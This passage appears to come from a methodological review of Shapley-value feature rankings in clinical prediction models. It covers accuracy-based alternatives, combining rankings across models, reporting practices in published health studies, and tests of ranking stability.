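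The ranking changed most strikingly with a version of xMICD that automatically chose reference diagnoses as different from each other as possible. The code for a do-not-resuscitate order became one of the most influential features, although it was not prominent when the codes were separate features. Vatiwutipong and colleagues think this reveals a hidden clinical pattern. However, the feature measures resemblance to that code, and a patient can score highly without having such an order, so taking the ranking literally would give a reader the wrong idea of what was in the records.

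Grouping codes before training can reduce accuracy. In this study, yes-or-no categories generally predicted worse than separate codes. If the separate codes predict better, the analyst can train on them and group only the Shapley values, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Measuring accuracy instead of movement

The mean absolute Shapley value measures how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature. The analyst shuffles one column among the patients in a test set, runs the same model again and records how much its error increases. Related columns, such as monthly and yearly visit counts, need to be shuffled together so that each patient's values stay consistent.

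SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies Shapley's rule to accuracy. Its value function is the reduction in average error that a group of features brings:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\ell$ is a measure of error, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction and $f_S$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The SAGE values add up to the model's total improvement over predicting the average for everyone. An equivalent but slower calculation divides each patient's prediction error among the features and averages the signed results.

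Averaging over groups of features helps with duplicates, just as it does for single predictions. Removing one feature at a time and retraining the model makes perfectly correlated features look unimportant. Covert and colleagues point out that testing each feature alone underrates features that are useful only in combination. SAGE evaluates features both alone and in combination, and its conditional definition gives perfectly correlated features equal credit.

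Ranking features by their contribution to accuracy can reverse the order of the rare diagnosis and the common condition. Suppose the outcome is a continuous score, the linear model has the correct coefficients, the features are independent and error is measured by the squared difference. Each feature's SAGE value is then $\beta^2p(1-p)$, and its permutation importance is exactly twice that. The rare diagnosis now ranks first, with a SAGE value of 0.040 compared with 0.022 for the common condition, because squaring gives large effects more weight. Both rankings are valid, since one describes the average movement of predictions and the other the average reduction in squared error.

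The two kinds of measure differ most when a model has learned noise. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained 12 types of model to predict which of 199 tumor peptides provoke an immune response. One column recorded which of 173 genes each peptide came from. In the five types of model that fit a separate weight to each gene, this column accounted for 68.7 to 81.7 percent of the total mean absolute Shapley value. But retraining all 12 types without it lowered their average balanced accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.714.

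González then shuffled the categorical columns, including the genes, among the peptides and retrained the models. In four of the five models, the shuffled gene column received about the same share as the real one. There was barely more than one peptide per gene, so the models could use the gene to memorize individual outcomes. González also calculated the Shapley values on the same peptides used for training, which probably made the problem worse, since most genes in a held-out sample would have been new to the model. Health-record datasets are usually much larger, but a column of physician or clinic identifiers with a few patients each could cause the same problem.

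A feature can also keep affecting predictions after it stops being useful. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, trained on one year of data and applied to the next three. Dividing the model's error among its features showed that a feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first reduced the error but eventually increased it, because a change in technology and staffing had altered the length of one procedure. A feature's mean absolute Shapley value would not reveal this because it is calculated without the outcomes.

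Accuracy measures are also limited because they require known outcomes. Only about 400 of the roughly one million Ontario test instances were positive for retinopathy, so estimates of a rare feature's effect on accuracy would depend on very few cases. The mean absolute Shapley value can use every patient, including recent ones whose outcomes are not yet known.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit features the model does not use, if they correlate with important ones, and that it gives most features some importance, which makes the list unmanageably long. The first objection applies to SAGE's conditional definition but not to Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm, which is interventional and so gives unused features zero. A SAGE ranking also does not necessarily show which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey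 cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good subset of features.

For listing the features that drive a model's predictions, the mean absolute Shapley value is a more direct measure than permutation importance. Permutation importance on held-out patients is still worth adding because it takes little extra computation. A feature that ranks high on mean absolute Shapley value but has a permutation importance near zero deserves investigation, because it may be noise or may duplicate information in another column.

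### Combining rankings across models

A study with several outcomes or models has several feature rankings, and the mean absolute Shapley values behind them may not be comparable. One model may be explained in log-odds and another in probabilities, and even on the same scale, a model with more widely spread predictions will have larger values. Some researchers therefore combine the ranks instead. The Borda count, originally a voting method, gives each feature points according to its position in each ranking and adds them up.

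Tong, Ziegeler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals tissue pathology and psychosocial drivers of opioid prescription*, used a modified Borda count to rank features. They studied electronic records of 4,077 patients with chronic low back pain from the University of California, San Francisco. They used separate models to compare patients who received no medication, anti-inflammatory drugs or opioids, in six pairings. Within each model, they ranked only the features with a mean SHAP value above 0.01 (presumably the mean absolute value, since signed means tend toward zero) and gave the rest zero points. They scaled each model's points to sum to one, then added each feature's points across the models.

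Here is how the method would work for two invented models, with three features above the threshold in model A and five in model B:

| Feature | Value in A | Points in A | Value in B | Points in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admission | 0.30 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.11 | 4/15 = 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Age | 0.10 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.12 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Emergency visits | 0.02 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.10 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 0.37 |
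| Medications | below 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 2/15 = 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Diabetes | below 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | 1/15 = 0.07 | 0.07 |

The method ignores the size of the gaps between features' values. In model A, prior admission has three times the value of age, but this counts as a lead of one place, the same as age's tiny lead in model B. The scaling also gives first place more points in a model with fewer features above the threshold. Using a fixed threshold of 0.01 for every model compares values across models, which the method is meant to avoid.

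In the back-pain study, the year of the patient's first imaging scan ranked first in the combined ranking of the best models, followed by race or ethnicity and spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. Tong and colleagues link the year's effect to changes in prescribing guidelines. The ranking deserves caution because the 36 models had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.71, and the method gives a weak model as much weight as a better one. The six pairings also reuse the same patients, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies.

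A combined ranking can hide differences between outcomes. Arthritis of the facet joints in the spine raised the predicted chance of an anti-inflammatory prescription in one comparison and lowered the predicted chance of an opioid prescription in another, but a points total cannot show that the contributions went in opposite directions. When models predict different outcomes, as these do, showing separate rankings side by side is more informative. Combining ranks makes more sense for several models of the same outcome in the same population, if each predicts reasonably well.

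## How health studies report their top features

Readers of a published ranking can seldom recalculate it, because privacy rules restrict access to the patient records. They have to judge it from a plot, a short methods paragraph and a few sentences of interpretation. Studies tend to name the top features clearly but leave out some of the choices that determined their order. They also tend to shift from describing the model's predictions to making claims about the patients' health or costs.

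### The Ontario diabetes-complications ranking

Ravaut and colleagues' Ontario model for five diabetes complications had an average AUC of 0.777 on test patients, with individual AUCs ranging from 0.689 for amputation to 0.844 for severe high or low blood sugar. For each complication, a bar chart shows the eight features with the highest mean absolute Shapley values and the dataset each came from.

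Age is in the top eight for all five complications, but most of the other top features differ. Diagnosis history is in the top eight for blood-sugar emergencies and retinopathy, but not for tissue infection, cardiovascular events or amputation. The bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Among the 1 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk of a blood-sugar emergency, the average age was 21.8, compared with 60.9 in the whole cohort. Being young therefore appears to raise this prediction, probably because the cohort includes people with type 1 diabetes, which often starts early in life. One would expect being young to lower the prediction for cardiovascular events, yet the two bars for age could look the same.

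The averages come from 10,000 random test instances according to the figure caption, but 100,000 according to the methods section. The difference probably matters little for the top of the list. The team dropped categories that appeared in fewer than 1 percent of records, so the rarest remaining category would occur about 100 times in the smaller sample, give or take 10. Its mean absolute Shapley value would then typically be off by about 5 percent, compared with less than 2 percent in the larger sample. An error of 5 percent could swap two neighboring features but would not move a feature from the middle of the list to the top.

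More importantly, the team made the unusual choice to train one model for all five complications, with the complication as an extra input column, rather than a separate model for each. Cardiovascular events are 27 times as common as retinopathy in the test data, so if the background data mix all five complications, the Shapley values will attribute much of any retinopathy prediction to this column. The analyst can avoid this by using background rows for the same complication. Anyone who explains such a model should say how they handled the column.

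Ravaut and colleagues describe the sample and the averaging in their methods section but do not name the value function, the background data or the output scale. The value function matters because they kept as few as one in ten negative instances for training, and undersampling distorts path-dependent values.

Ravaut and colleagues drew their main conclusions from the socio-demographic features. Age, sex, immigration status (including how long immigrants had lived in Canada) and neighborhood characteristics (including ethnic concentration) consistently appeared in the top 20. They conclude that social determinants of health can be highly predictive of severe outcomes, even when measured only at the census level. They add that planners could use such a model to direct resources and address health disparities.

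The ranking supports the conclusion about prediction. The suggestion about disparities needs more care, because immigrants made up a smaller share of the top 1 percent than of the cohort for every complication. The top 1 percent also lived in areas with less ethnic marginalization. Allocating resources by predicted risk would therefore tend to favor long-term residents. That may be appropriate if immigrants have fewer complications, as earlier research cited in the paper suggests, but the rank of the immigration features cannot show whether they do. According to the figure caption, the contributions "do not represent causal effects".

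### The same features can work in opposite directions

The Ontario group also built a model of who will develop type 2 diabetes. Ravaut, Harish and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data*, used more than 300 features to predict onset five years ahead in a cohort of 2.1 million residents, with an AUC of 0.803. They put the Shapley results in the supplement. In the main text they compare patients at different levels of predicted risk:

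| Predicted risk | Mean age | Women | Immigrants | Ethnic marginalization of area (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.3 | 59.6% | 38.8% | 4.22 |
| Next 5% | 59.4 | 42.3% | 26.5% | 3.85 |
| Next 15% | 58.3 | 40.8% | 16.5% | 3.44 |
| Bottom 79% | 31.8 | 55.3% | 11.4% | 3.38 |

Immigrants were heavily overrepresented among people with the highest predicted risk of diabetes but underrepresented among those with the highest predicted risk of complications. Two bar charts, one for each outcome, could rank immigration features equally high without showing this difference, so a table by risk level is useful alongside a ranking.

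The table cannot replace the ranking, because it describes who receives high predictions but not which features produced them. A feature that the model ignores can still differ between risk groups if it correlates with one that the model uses. The share of women falls and then rises again down the table, but these figures do not show whether the model uses sex. The paper overreaches when it treats the risk groups as reflecting the variables and thresholds in the model. It is more careful about causes, stating that the model captured correlations and "not causal pathways".

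Another Ontario model predicts avoidable hospital stays among people aged 65 to 74, meaning stays that good primary care might have prevented, such as those for asthma or heart failure. Earlier ambulatory visits, earlier avoidable stays, certain prescriptions, latitude and rural residence contribute to its predictions. The leading features differ between patients who have already had an avoidable stay and those who have not, so one overall ranking blends two patterns. Ranking the features separately for each group would be more useful to a planner who wants to prevent first avoidable stays.

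Harish and colleagues conclude that the Ontario models use their predictors in "intuitive and defensible ways". Experts' recognition of the top features is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because age and earlier admissions would look plausible near the top of almost any list, even if the analyst had calculated the values badly.

### Several models on the same records

A study that fits both a linear model and a tree ensemble can compare their feature rankings. Sharma (2023), in *Predicting Adverse Outcomes in At-Risk Populations with Machine Learning Methods*, predicted harm within 30 days of a patient filling an opioid prescription in Alberta. The 2018 validation data covered almost 2 million dispensations to 393,023 patients. Logistic regression and XGBoost each reached an AUC of 0.88. When a linear model predicts as well as a tree ensemble, explaining both takes little extra work,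 and the linear model's Shapley values are easy to check against its coefficients. If a feature's Shapley values differ greatly between the two models, the data alone do not determine how important it is.

Sharma also compared logistic regression's accuracy on different databases and found that classifiers did better with hospital and physician claims than with prescription history alone. A health system deciding which databases to link can use this comparison more directly than a list of top features.

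Reid, Pravinkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services*, compared five types of model in Lanarkshire, Scotland. The data covered 17,437 people who had made at least three emergency visits in 2021–22. The models sorted them into low attenders with three or four visits, a middle group with five to ten, and 348 high attenders with more than ten. These are some of the importance values they published:

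| Feature | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute inpatient episodes | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Age group | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| Died during the year | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Deprivation quintile | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Digestive disease | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

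Acute inpatient episodes had the highest positive Shapley value in every model, but age had the largest absolute value in the support vector machine. Death had nine times as much weight in logistic regression as in the random forest, while digestive disease had about half as much.

Reid and colleagues call these numbers Shapley values, but they used a simpler method. They set one feature to zero for every patient, left the others unchanged, and recorded how much the prediction changed. They acknowledge that this ignores the groups and weights in Shapley's formula. The method also gives too little credit to overlapping features. The data contain both individual long-term conditions and a count of them, so setting a disease's column to zero does not remove it from the count.

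Using zero causes a further problem. For a diagnosis, zero means that the patient does not have it. But the age groups run from 1 to 6 and the deprivation quintiles from 1 to 5, so zero stands for an age group and a level of deprivation that don't exist. Suppose a linear score falls by 0.05 with each age group. Age would then contribute −0.30 for the oldest patients and −0.05 for the youngest. Numbering the groups from 0 to 5 would change these values to −0.25 and 0, even though the patients and predictions were the same. Interventional Shapley values would not change, because the background data would be renumbered too.

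Agreement among the five models is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since all of them share the same patients and the same zeros. Of the 92 high attenders in the test data, logistic regression identified 61 and the random forest only 11, so the random forest's list is a poor guide to what distinguishes the most frequent attenders. The predictors also come from the same year as the visits, so an inpatient episode may have begun with one of the emergency visits it is used to predict.

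### One ranking for each department

Differences between hospital departments can justify separate models. Stahl-Toyota, Dönnhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models incorporating somatic and mental comorbidities for prolonged length-of-stay prediction*, studied 28,536 inpatient cases in six departments of Heidelberg University Hospital. They set the threshold for a prolonged stay separately for each department, from 9 days in cardiology to 26 in hematology. They then tried four types of model in each department and explained the one with the highest AUC. The number of physical (somatic) diagnosis codes ranked first everywhere, but the features below it varied:

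| Department | Model explained | AUC | Other leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | XGBoost | 0.76 | Genitourinary main diagnosis, age, tumor as main diagnosis, adjustment disorder |
| General and psychosomatic | Random forest | 0.72 | Respiratory disease, circulatory disease, heart failure, hypertension |
| Cardiology | XGBoost | 0.80 | Blood and immune disorders, circulatory disease, respiratory disease, age |
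| Gastroenterology | Random forest | 0.79 | Infections, general symptoms, digestive disease, respiratory disease |
| Hematology | Random forest | 0.89 | Blood and immune disorders, general symptoms, tumor as main diagnosis, skin disease |
| Medical oncology | Logistic regression | 0.82 | Blood and immune disorders, general symptoms, tumor as main diagnosis, digestive disease |

The ranks in this table can be compared across departments, but the underlying values cannot, because SHAP's default scale differs between random forests and XGBoost. Stahl-Toyota and colleagues warn in their plot caption that the horizontal scale depends on the model type.

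They suspect that the number of codes had such large Shapley values partly because it is a count, while almost all other features are yes-or-no. This fits the earlier finding that a feature's spread affects its mean absolute Shapley value. They also point out that health systems limit the number of codes in a record. In the hospital data of UK Biobank, a large research database, the limit is 20 codes for England, 14 for Wales and 6 for Scotland. A feature that ranks first in Heidelberg could therefore rank lower in a database with fewer fields.

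The published rankings use training data because the aim was to show what the models had learned. The team also calculated averages for the test data. Printing the training and test results side by side would help readers spot features that the models used to memorize individual cases.

### What a percentage share refers to

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk stratification for long-term inpatient costs in mental disorders*, predicted three-year hospital costs for 3,396 adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital in Shenyang, China. Their gradient boosting model used ten features available on the day of admission. Payment method, such as employee insurance or paying out of pocket, came first:

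| Feature | Mean absolute Shapley value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | 0.481 | 28.7% |
| Comorbidity index, adjusted for age | 0.397 | 23.7% |
| Diagnosis group | 0.249 | 14.9% |
| Age | 0.221 | 13.2% |

Zhang and colleagues write that these four features account for over 80 percent of the model's predictions. More precisely, the four make up 80 percent of the total size of all the Shapley values. The model explains only 35 percent of the variation in log costs among test patients, so it would be wrong to conclude that payment method explains 28.7 percent of costs.

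If the log scale uses natural logarithms, a contribution of 0.481 multiplies or divides the predicted cost by about 1.6. The corresponding factor for age is about 1.25. Neither figure shows which payment methods raise the prediction, but the paper's table of observed costs is more helpful. Patients with employee insurance had a median cost of 93,345 yuan, compared with 10,173 yuan for those who paid out of pocket.

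The shares also depend on how the ten features divide up the information. Age has its own row but also adds points to the comorbidity index, so its 13.2 percent share probably understates its role. The researchers had to combine several yes-or-no columns into one value each for payment method and diagnosis group. They report averages "aggregated by original variable" but don't say whether they added the columns within each patient before taking absolute values. As shown earlier, the order of these steps can change the result.

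### Reading a bar chart, a beeswarm and a dependence plot

In a bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values, bar length is in the units of the model's output, so readers need to check whether these are log-odds, probability or log cost. They also need to check how many features the chart omits. A chart with eight bars from a model with 700 features omits 692, whose combined contribution could be larger than that of the eight shown. An extra bar for all the remaining features would show their combined contribution. Bar charts can also make trivial differences look like a clear ranking, so features with nearly equal bars are best treated as tied.

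A **beeswarm plot** has one dot per patient and also shows the direction and spread of a feature's effects. Dots to the right of zero are patients whose prediction the feature raised, and dots to the left are those whose prediction it lowered. In the Heidelberg plots, red means "true" for a yes-or-no feature. Tobacco use lowered the predicted chance of a prolonged stay in the general and psychosomatic department, so its red dots should lie mainly to the left.

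Color is only useful if the feature has a natural order. In the Shenyang plot, yellow stands for high values and purple for low ones. That works for age, but payment methods have no high or low end. A separate row or a small table for each category would be clearer. The widths of two swarms in different panels can be compared directly only if the panels share a horizontal scale.

A **dependence plot** shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its Shapley value on the vertical axis, and a dot for each patient. For the invented linear model of hospital admission used earlier, the plot for age is a straight line with a slope of 0.05 per year. It crosses zero at 60, the average age in the background data, and reaches 1.00 at 80. With the geriatric background, the line moves down by 1.00 and crosses zero at 80. The zero point marks the average age in the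 background data, not the age at which risk begins.

In a tree ensemble, patients with the same feature value can have different Shapley values for that feature. In the 100-patient tree, the interventional value of a prior admission was 2.1 for patients under 75 and 3.7 for older patients. A dependence plot would show two heights above "prior admission", and coloring the dots by age would reveal the interaction. With conditional values, correlation between features can produce vertical spread without any interaction. In the earlier model that used only admissions, the conditional value of the same high admission count was 0.6 or 1.4, depending on the patient's emergency visits.

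The ends of a dependence plot should be read with caution because they often represent very few patients. A curve that bends sharply beyond 20 emergency visits may depend on a handful of people. A histogram under the plot shows where the data are sparse.

### Describing the ranking in words

Even careful studies describe influences on a model's predictions as if they were influences on outcomes. Zhang and colleagues state that a high Shapley value does not mean that changing the feature would change actual costs, yet their abstract lists "dominant cost drivers". In the Heidelberg paper, Stahl-Toyota and colleagues write that the length of stay of cardiology patients "was most influenced by" certain diseases, although the values describe only a model's predictions. Reid and colleagues go further and propose the top features of high attenders as targets for interventions to reduce emergency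 visits.

Sarpong and Commey list several such misreadings from applied papers. One is to treat a feature's Shapley value as the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit. In the linear example, age contributes 1.00 to the 80-year-old's log-odds, but one more year adds only 0.05. Another is to conclude that a higher-ranked feature matters more for the disease itself. A sentence that names the model and the quantity is safer than "payment method drives costs". For example, the ranking supports "Among test patients, payment method moved the model's predicted log cost more than any other feature."

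### What a report must state

To reproduce a ranking, another analyst with access to the same records and model would need six pieces of information. Most of them correspond to items in a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 for studies that split predictions into contributions from features:

| Information | What to state | Item in the 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Log-odds, probability or another scale, before or after recalibration | R1 |
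| Value function | Interventional, conditional or path-dependent, with the software version and settings | R4, and R5 for the algorithm |
| Background data | Source population, dates, number of rows, and whether patients can repeat | R3 |
| Sample explained | Training or held-out data, number of rows and patients, and how the analyst selected them | Partly R1 |
| Grouping | Which columns belong together, and whether the analyst added them before taking absolute values | R2 |
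| Uncertainty | Ranges for the values or ranks, and what varied to produce them | Partly R7 |

The checklist covers explanations of single predictions, so it omits some details relevant to rankings. It has an item on whether the values are local or aggregated, but no separate item on the patients included in the average. Its item on uncertainty covers random seeds and approximation error, but not how much a ranking would change with new patients or a retrained model.

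Such uncertainty can easily go unreported, as it does in an example that accompanies the checklist. Sarpong and Commey describe a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference rows, and record "no sampling error" because the algorithm is exact. The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another random 1,000 would give slightly different values.

The remaining checklist items are the axioms the method satisfies, checks that the explanation responds to the model, measures of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. They are more useful for judging a ranking than for reproducing it. Sarpong and Commey proposed the checklist, but no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

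TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. It covers details such as the cohort, the outcome, the predictors and the model's performance. A ranking is hard to interpret without these details, but they don't determine the Shapley values. In the Shenyang study, Zhang and colleagues followed the guideline, which they call TRIPOD-AI, and reported the log-cost scale, the software package and a background of 200 test patients. It is still unclear from their methods section how many patients they averaged over and how they combined the columns for each category. A study of this kind needs to report both the details TRIPOD+AI covers and how it calculated the Shapley values.

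Uncertainty is the item studies most often leave out, even when they already have what they need to report it. Ravaut and colleagues retrained their complications model five times and gave the range of average AUCs, 0.777 to 0.779. They could have used the same five models to give a range for every bar in the chart. Zhang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the model's accuracy from 1,000 resamples of the test patients, but gave the 0.481 for payment method without an interval.

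The full statement can be short. For an invented readmission model, it could read: "We calculated interventional Shapley values in log-odds, before recalibration, with SHAP's tree explainer. The background was 5,000 random patients from the 2024 population, with one row each. For each patient, we added the Shapley values for the monthly, quarterly and yearly visit counts. We then averaged absolute values over 50,000 held-out patients. The ranges come from ten retrained models, each with a new background sample." Another analyst could repeat the calculation if a supplement gave the software version, the code and a list of the column groups.

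## Testing whether a ranking is stable and describes the model

If an analyst repeats a ranking with different patients, a new background sample or a retrained model, the Shapley values will differ slightly and some features will change places. These repeats show which positions are reliable. They do not show how the model responds when a feature changes, because a feature's Shapley value can rise while the prediction falls. To find that out, the analyst has to run the model on altered inputs or retrain it without the feature.

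### Four sources of change

An analyst can measure each source of change by varying it and holding the others fixed:

| Source | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients explained | Resample patients and average again | Model and background data |
| Background data | Draw a new background sample and recalculate the values | Model and patients explained |
| Training | Retrain with a new random seed, or on resampled patients | Background data, patients explained, type of model |
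| Choice of model | Explain every model with similar accuracy | All the data |

Resampling the patients whose predictions were explained takes very little computation, because it reuses Shapley values the analyst already has. The analyst draws patients at random with replacement, averages the absolute Shapley values for each feature, and repeats this about 1,000 times. If a patient has several rows, they all have to be drawn together, because treating near-identical rows as independent makes the averages look more certain than they are.

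Each new background sample requires recomputing the Shapley values, but about 20 samples are usually enough to show whether the choice of sample matters for the ranking. If it does, the remedy is a larger background sample. Path-dependent Shapley values don't need this check because they use branch counts from training instead of a background sample.

Retraining on the same data with a different random seed shows how much the ranking depends on chance in the training algorithm. Retraining on resampled patients also shows how much it depends on which patients are in the data, and the ranking usually varies more. The patients whose predictions will be explained should be set aside before resampling, so that none of them enters a training set. Any tuning or feature selection should be repeated for each resample, since it can change the ranking too.

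To test whether the ranking depends on the choice of model, the analyst sets a margin in advance, such as 0.005 of AUC, and explains every model within it. The result is a range of ranks, not a confidence interval, because these models are not a random sample.

Measuring each source of variation separately shows where extra effort would narrow the interval most. For example, suppose a feature's mean absolute Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.020 across retrained models and 0.005 across background samples. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is about 0.021, so a larger background sample would barely narrow the interval.

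### Reporting intervals for ranks

To get an interval for ranks, the analyst ranks all the features in every repeat and reports the middle 95 percent of each feature's ranks. An invented readmission model, retrained 200 times on resampled patients, might give this table:

| Feature | Mean absolute value (95% interval) | Rank (95% interval) | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | 0.42 (0.39–0.45) | 1 (1–1) | 100% |
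| Age | 0.31 (0.27–0.35) | 2 (2–3) | 98% |
| Emergency visits | 0.28 (0.22–0.34) | 3 (2–4) | 83% |
| Medications | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) | 4 (3–6) | 17% |
| Diabetes | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) | 5 (4–7) | 2% |

This table supports the claim that prior admissions rank first, but it does not establish whether age ranks above emergency visits. Counting the runs in which age ranks higher is a better test of that order than checking whether the intervals overlap, because two features' values can rise and fall together from one run to the next. Ten retrained models are too few for a 95 percent interval, so it is more honest to report the lowest and highest ranks.

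### How much rankings vary in recent studies

In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) predicted admission from information recorded on arrival at an emergency department in Phoenix, Arizona. They trained on 186,094 visits and tested on 58,151 from the following year. They explained their two best models, CatBoost (AUC 0.891) and XGBoost (0.885), on 3,000 random test visits.

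| Feature | CatBoost value (rank) | XGBoost value (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.6453 (1) | 0.6331 (2) |
| Triage urgency level | 0.6058 (2) | 0.6848 (1) |
| Temperature | 0.4335 (3) | 0.4020 (3) |
| Ambulance arrival | 0.1476 (9) | 0.1477 (10) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1465 (10) | 0.1545 (9) |

The models agree on ranks three to eight, but the top two features swap places, as do the ninth and tenth. In CatBoost, the mean absolute Shapley value of ambulance arrival is only 0.0011 higher than that of blood pressure. About 8 percent of test patients, or roughly 250 of the 3,000, came by ambulance. If arriving by ambulance has a similar effect on each prediction, the standard error of its mean absolute Shapley value is about 0.004, nearly four times the gap. Explaining all 58,151 visits would reduce the standard error to about 0.001.

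Brown and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the pattern does not depend on the algorithm. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because both models are boosted trees trained on the same visits. *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning* (Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues, 2026) compares more varied models on records of 4,080 deceased donors in Germany. Logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network predicted about equally well whether both kidneys would be discarded, and donor age and markers of kidney function dominated the Shapley values across models. The most influential columns include five summaries of creatinine, a blood test, such as its minimum and last value. Each algorithm had its own feature selection, so two models could pick different summaries and still rely on the same information. Comparing groups of related columns avoids mistaking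 such a difference for disagreement.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also rank features very differently. In González's study of 199 tumor peptides, logistic regression and AdaBoost, a boosted tree method, had balanced accuracies of 0.728 and 0.729. The source gene accounted for 68.7 percent of the total mean absolute Shapley value in logistic regression but only 3.7 percent in AdaBoost. The HLA allele, the variant of the immune molecule that displays the peptide, accounted for 14.3 and 47.9 percent, respectively. Explaining either model alone would have given a clear ranking without revealing this disagreement. This is an extreme case because the study had so few peptides.

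Luo and colleagues measured stability when they compared ways of selecting features to predict death. Their score is the overlap between repeated selections, adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. Keeping the half of the features with the highest mean absolute Shapley values scored 0.398, against 0.382 for a Lasso and 0.593 for their own method, GRASP. But under the usual formula, the maximum score depends on how many features a method keeps. It is 0.50 for the Shapley method, which kept 43 of 86 columns, and about 0.73 for GRASP, which kept 23. Both methods therefore reached about 80 percent of their maximum, and most of the gap between them comes from GRASP's shorter list. The selections came from five-fold partitioning, in which any two training sets share three-quarters of their patients, so selections from entirely new patients would probably vary more.

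### Changing how a feature is coded

A ranking can also change with the way a feature is recorded, and an analyst can exploit this. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this with XGBoost models of income and public health insurance, trained on US census survey data. In one experiment they grouped ages into bands, or merged categories of race, and retrained the model each time. Age moved by as much as 20 places in the rankings for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so a shift of 20 places must mean that each category is ranked as a separate column.

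This result may not be a fault in the explanation, because a model that sees only broad age bands has less information about age and may use it less. The second experiment is more worrying because the model stayed the same and only the data given to the explainer changed. For one person, putting ages into 12 equal bands and replacing each age with the median of its band moved age from first to fifth in the ranking. (The paper gives the size of the original value as 0.99 in one place and 0.59 in another.) In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

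For example, in the earlier linear model of hospital admission, the 80-year-old's contributions were 1.00 for age, 0.75 for emergency visits and 0.68 for prior admission. Suppose the analyst replaces every age over 50 with 68, the median of that group, and the background mean stays at 60. Age now contributes 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 and drops from first place to last. The explained risk also falls from 43 to 29 percent, so the values no longer explain the model's actual prediction.

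Hwang and colleagues checked whether the values in their altered explanations still added up to the same yes-or-no decision. They did for at least 88 percent of people when the age bands changed and for at least 98 percent when the race categories changed. The 80-year-old would pass this check too, since both risks are below 50 percent. Comparing the sum in log-odds with the model's original output would expose the change. An auditor should therefore ask for the original records and the code that transforms them, as well as the model.

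### A rising Shapley value and a falling prediction

A dependence plot for age can slope upward even when increasing a patient's age lowers the model's predicted risk. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give an example from a public heart-disease dataset in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They trained a boosted tree model and plotted the interventional Shapley values for age for one patient and that patient's 50 nearest neighbors. The values rose with age. But when they changed only this patient's age and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

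An invented model with two features shows how both can be true. It gives these scores:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No angina during exercise | 0 | 4 |
| Angina during exercise | 6 | 5 |

Suppose 20 percent of patients have angina and half of each group is older. Being older raises the score by 4 for most patients but lowers it by 1 for those with angina. The average effect is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. With two features, changing a patient's age changes the interventional value for age by

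$$\Delta\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average effect}+\text{patient's own effect})$$

For a patient with angina, this is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The value for age rises from −0.5 to 0.5, but the prediction falls from 6 to 5 because the value for angina falls from 3.8 to 1.8. A dependence plot for age doesn't show the change in the value for angina. In the heart-disease data, the values for angina among neighbors who had it ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so they too depended on other features.

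Additive models do not have this problem. An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, so a change in age has the same effect on every patient's output. The average effect therefore equals the patient's own effect, and the other features' Shapley values do not change. The dependence plot then shows the model's response exactly, apart from a constant. Logistic regression is additive in log-odds, as is a boosted model whose trees have only one split. The analyst still needs the whole plot to find the direction of the response, because a single Shapley value does not give it, as the earlier example of a patient at the peak of a curve showed.

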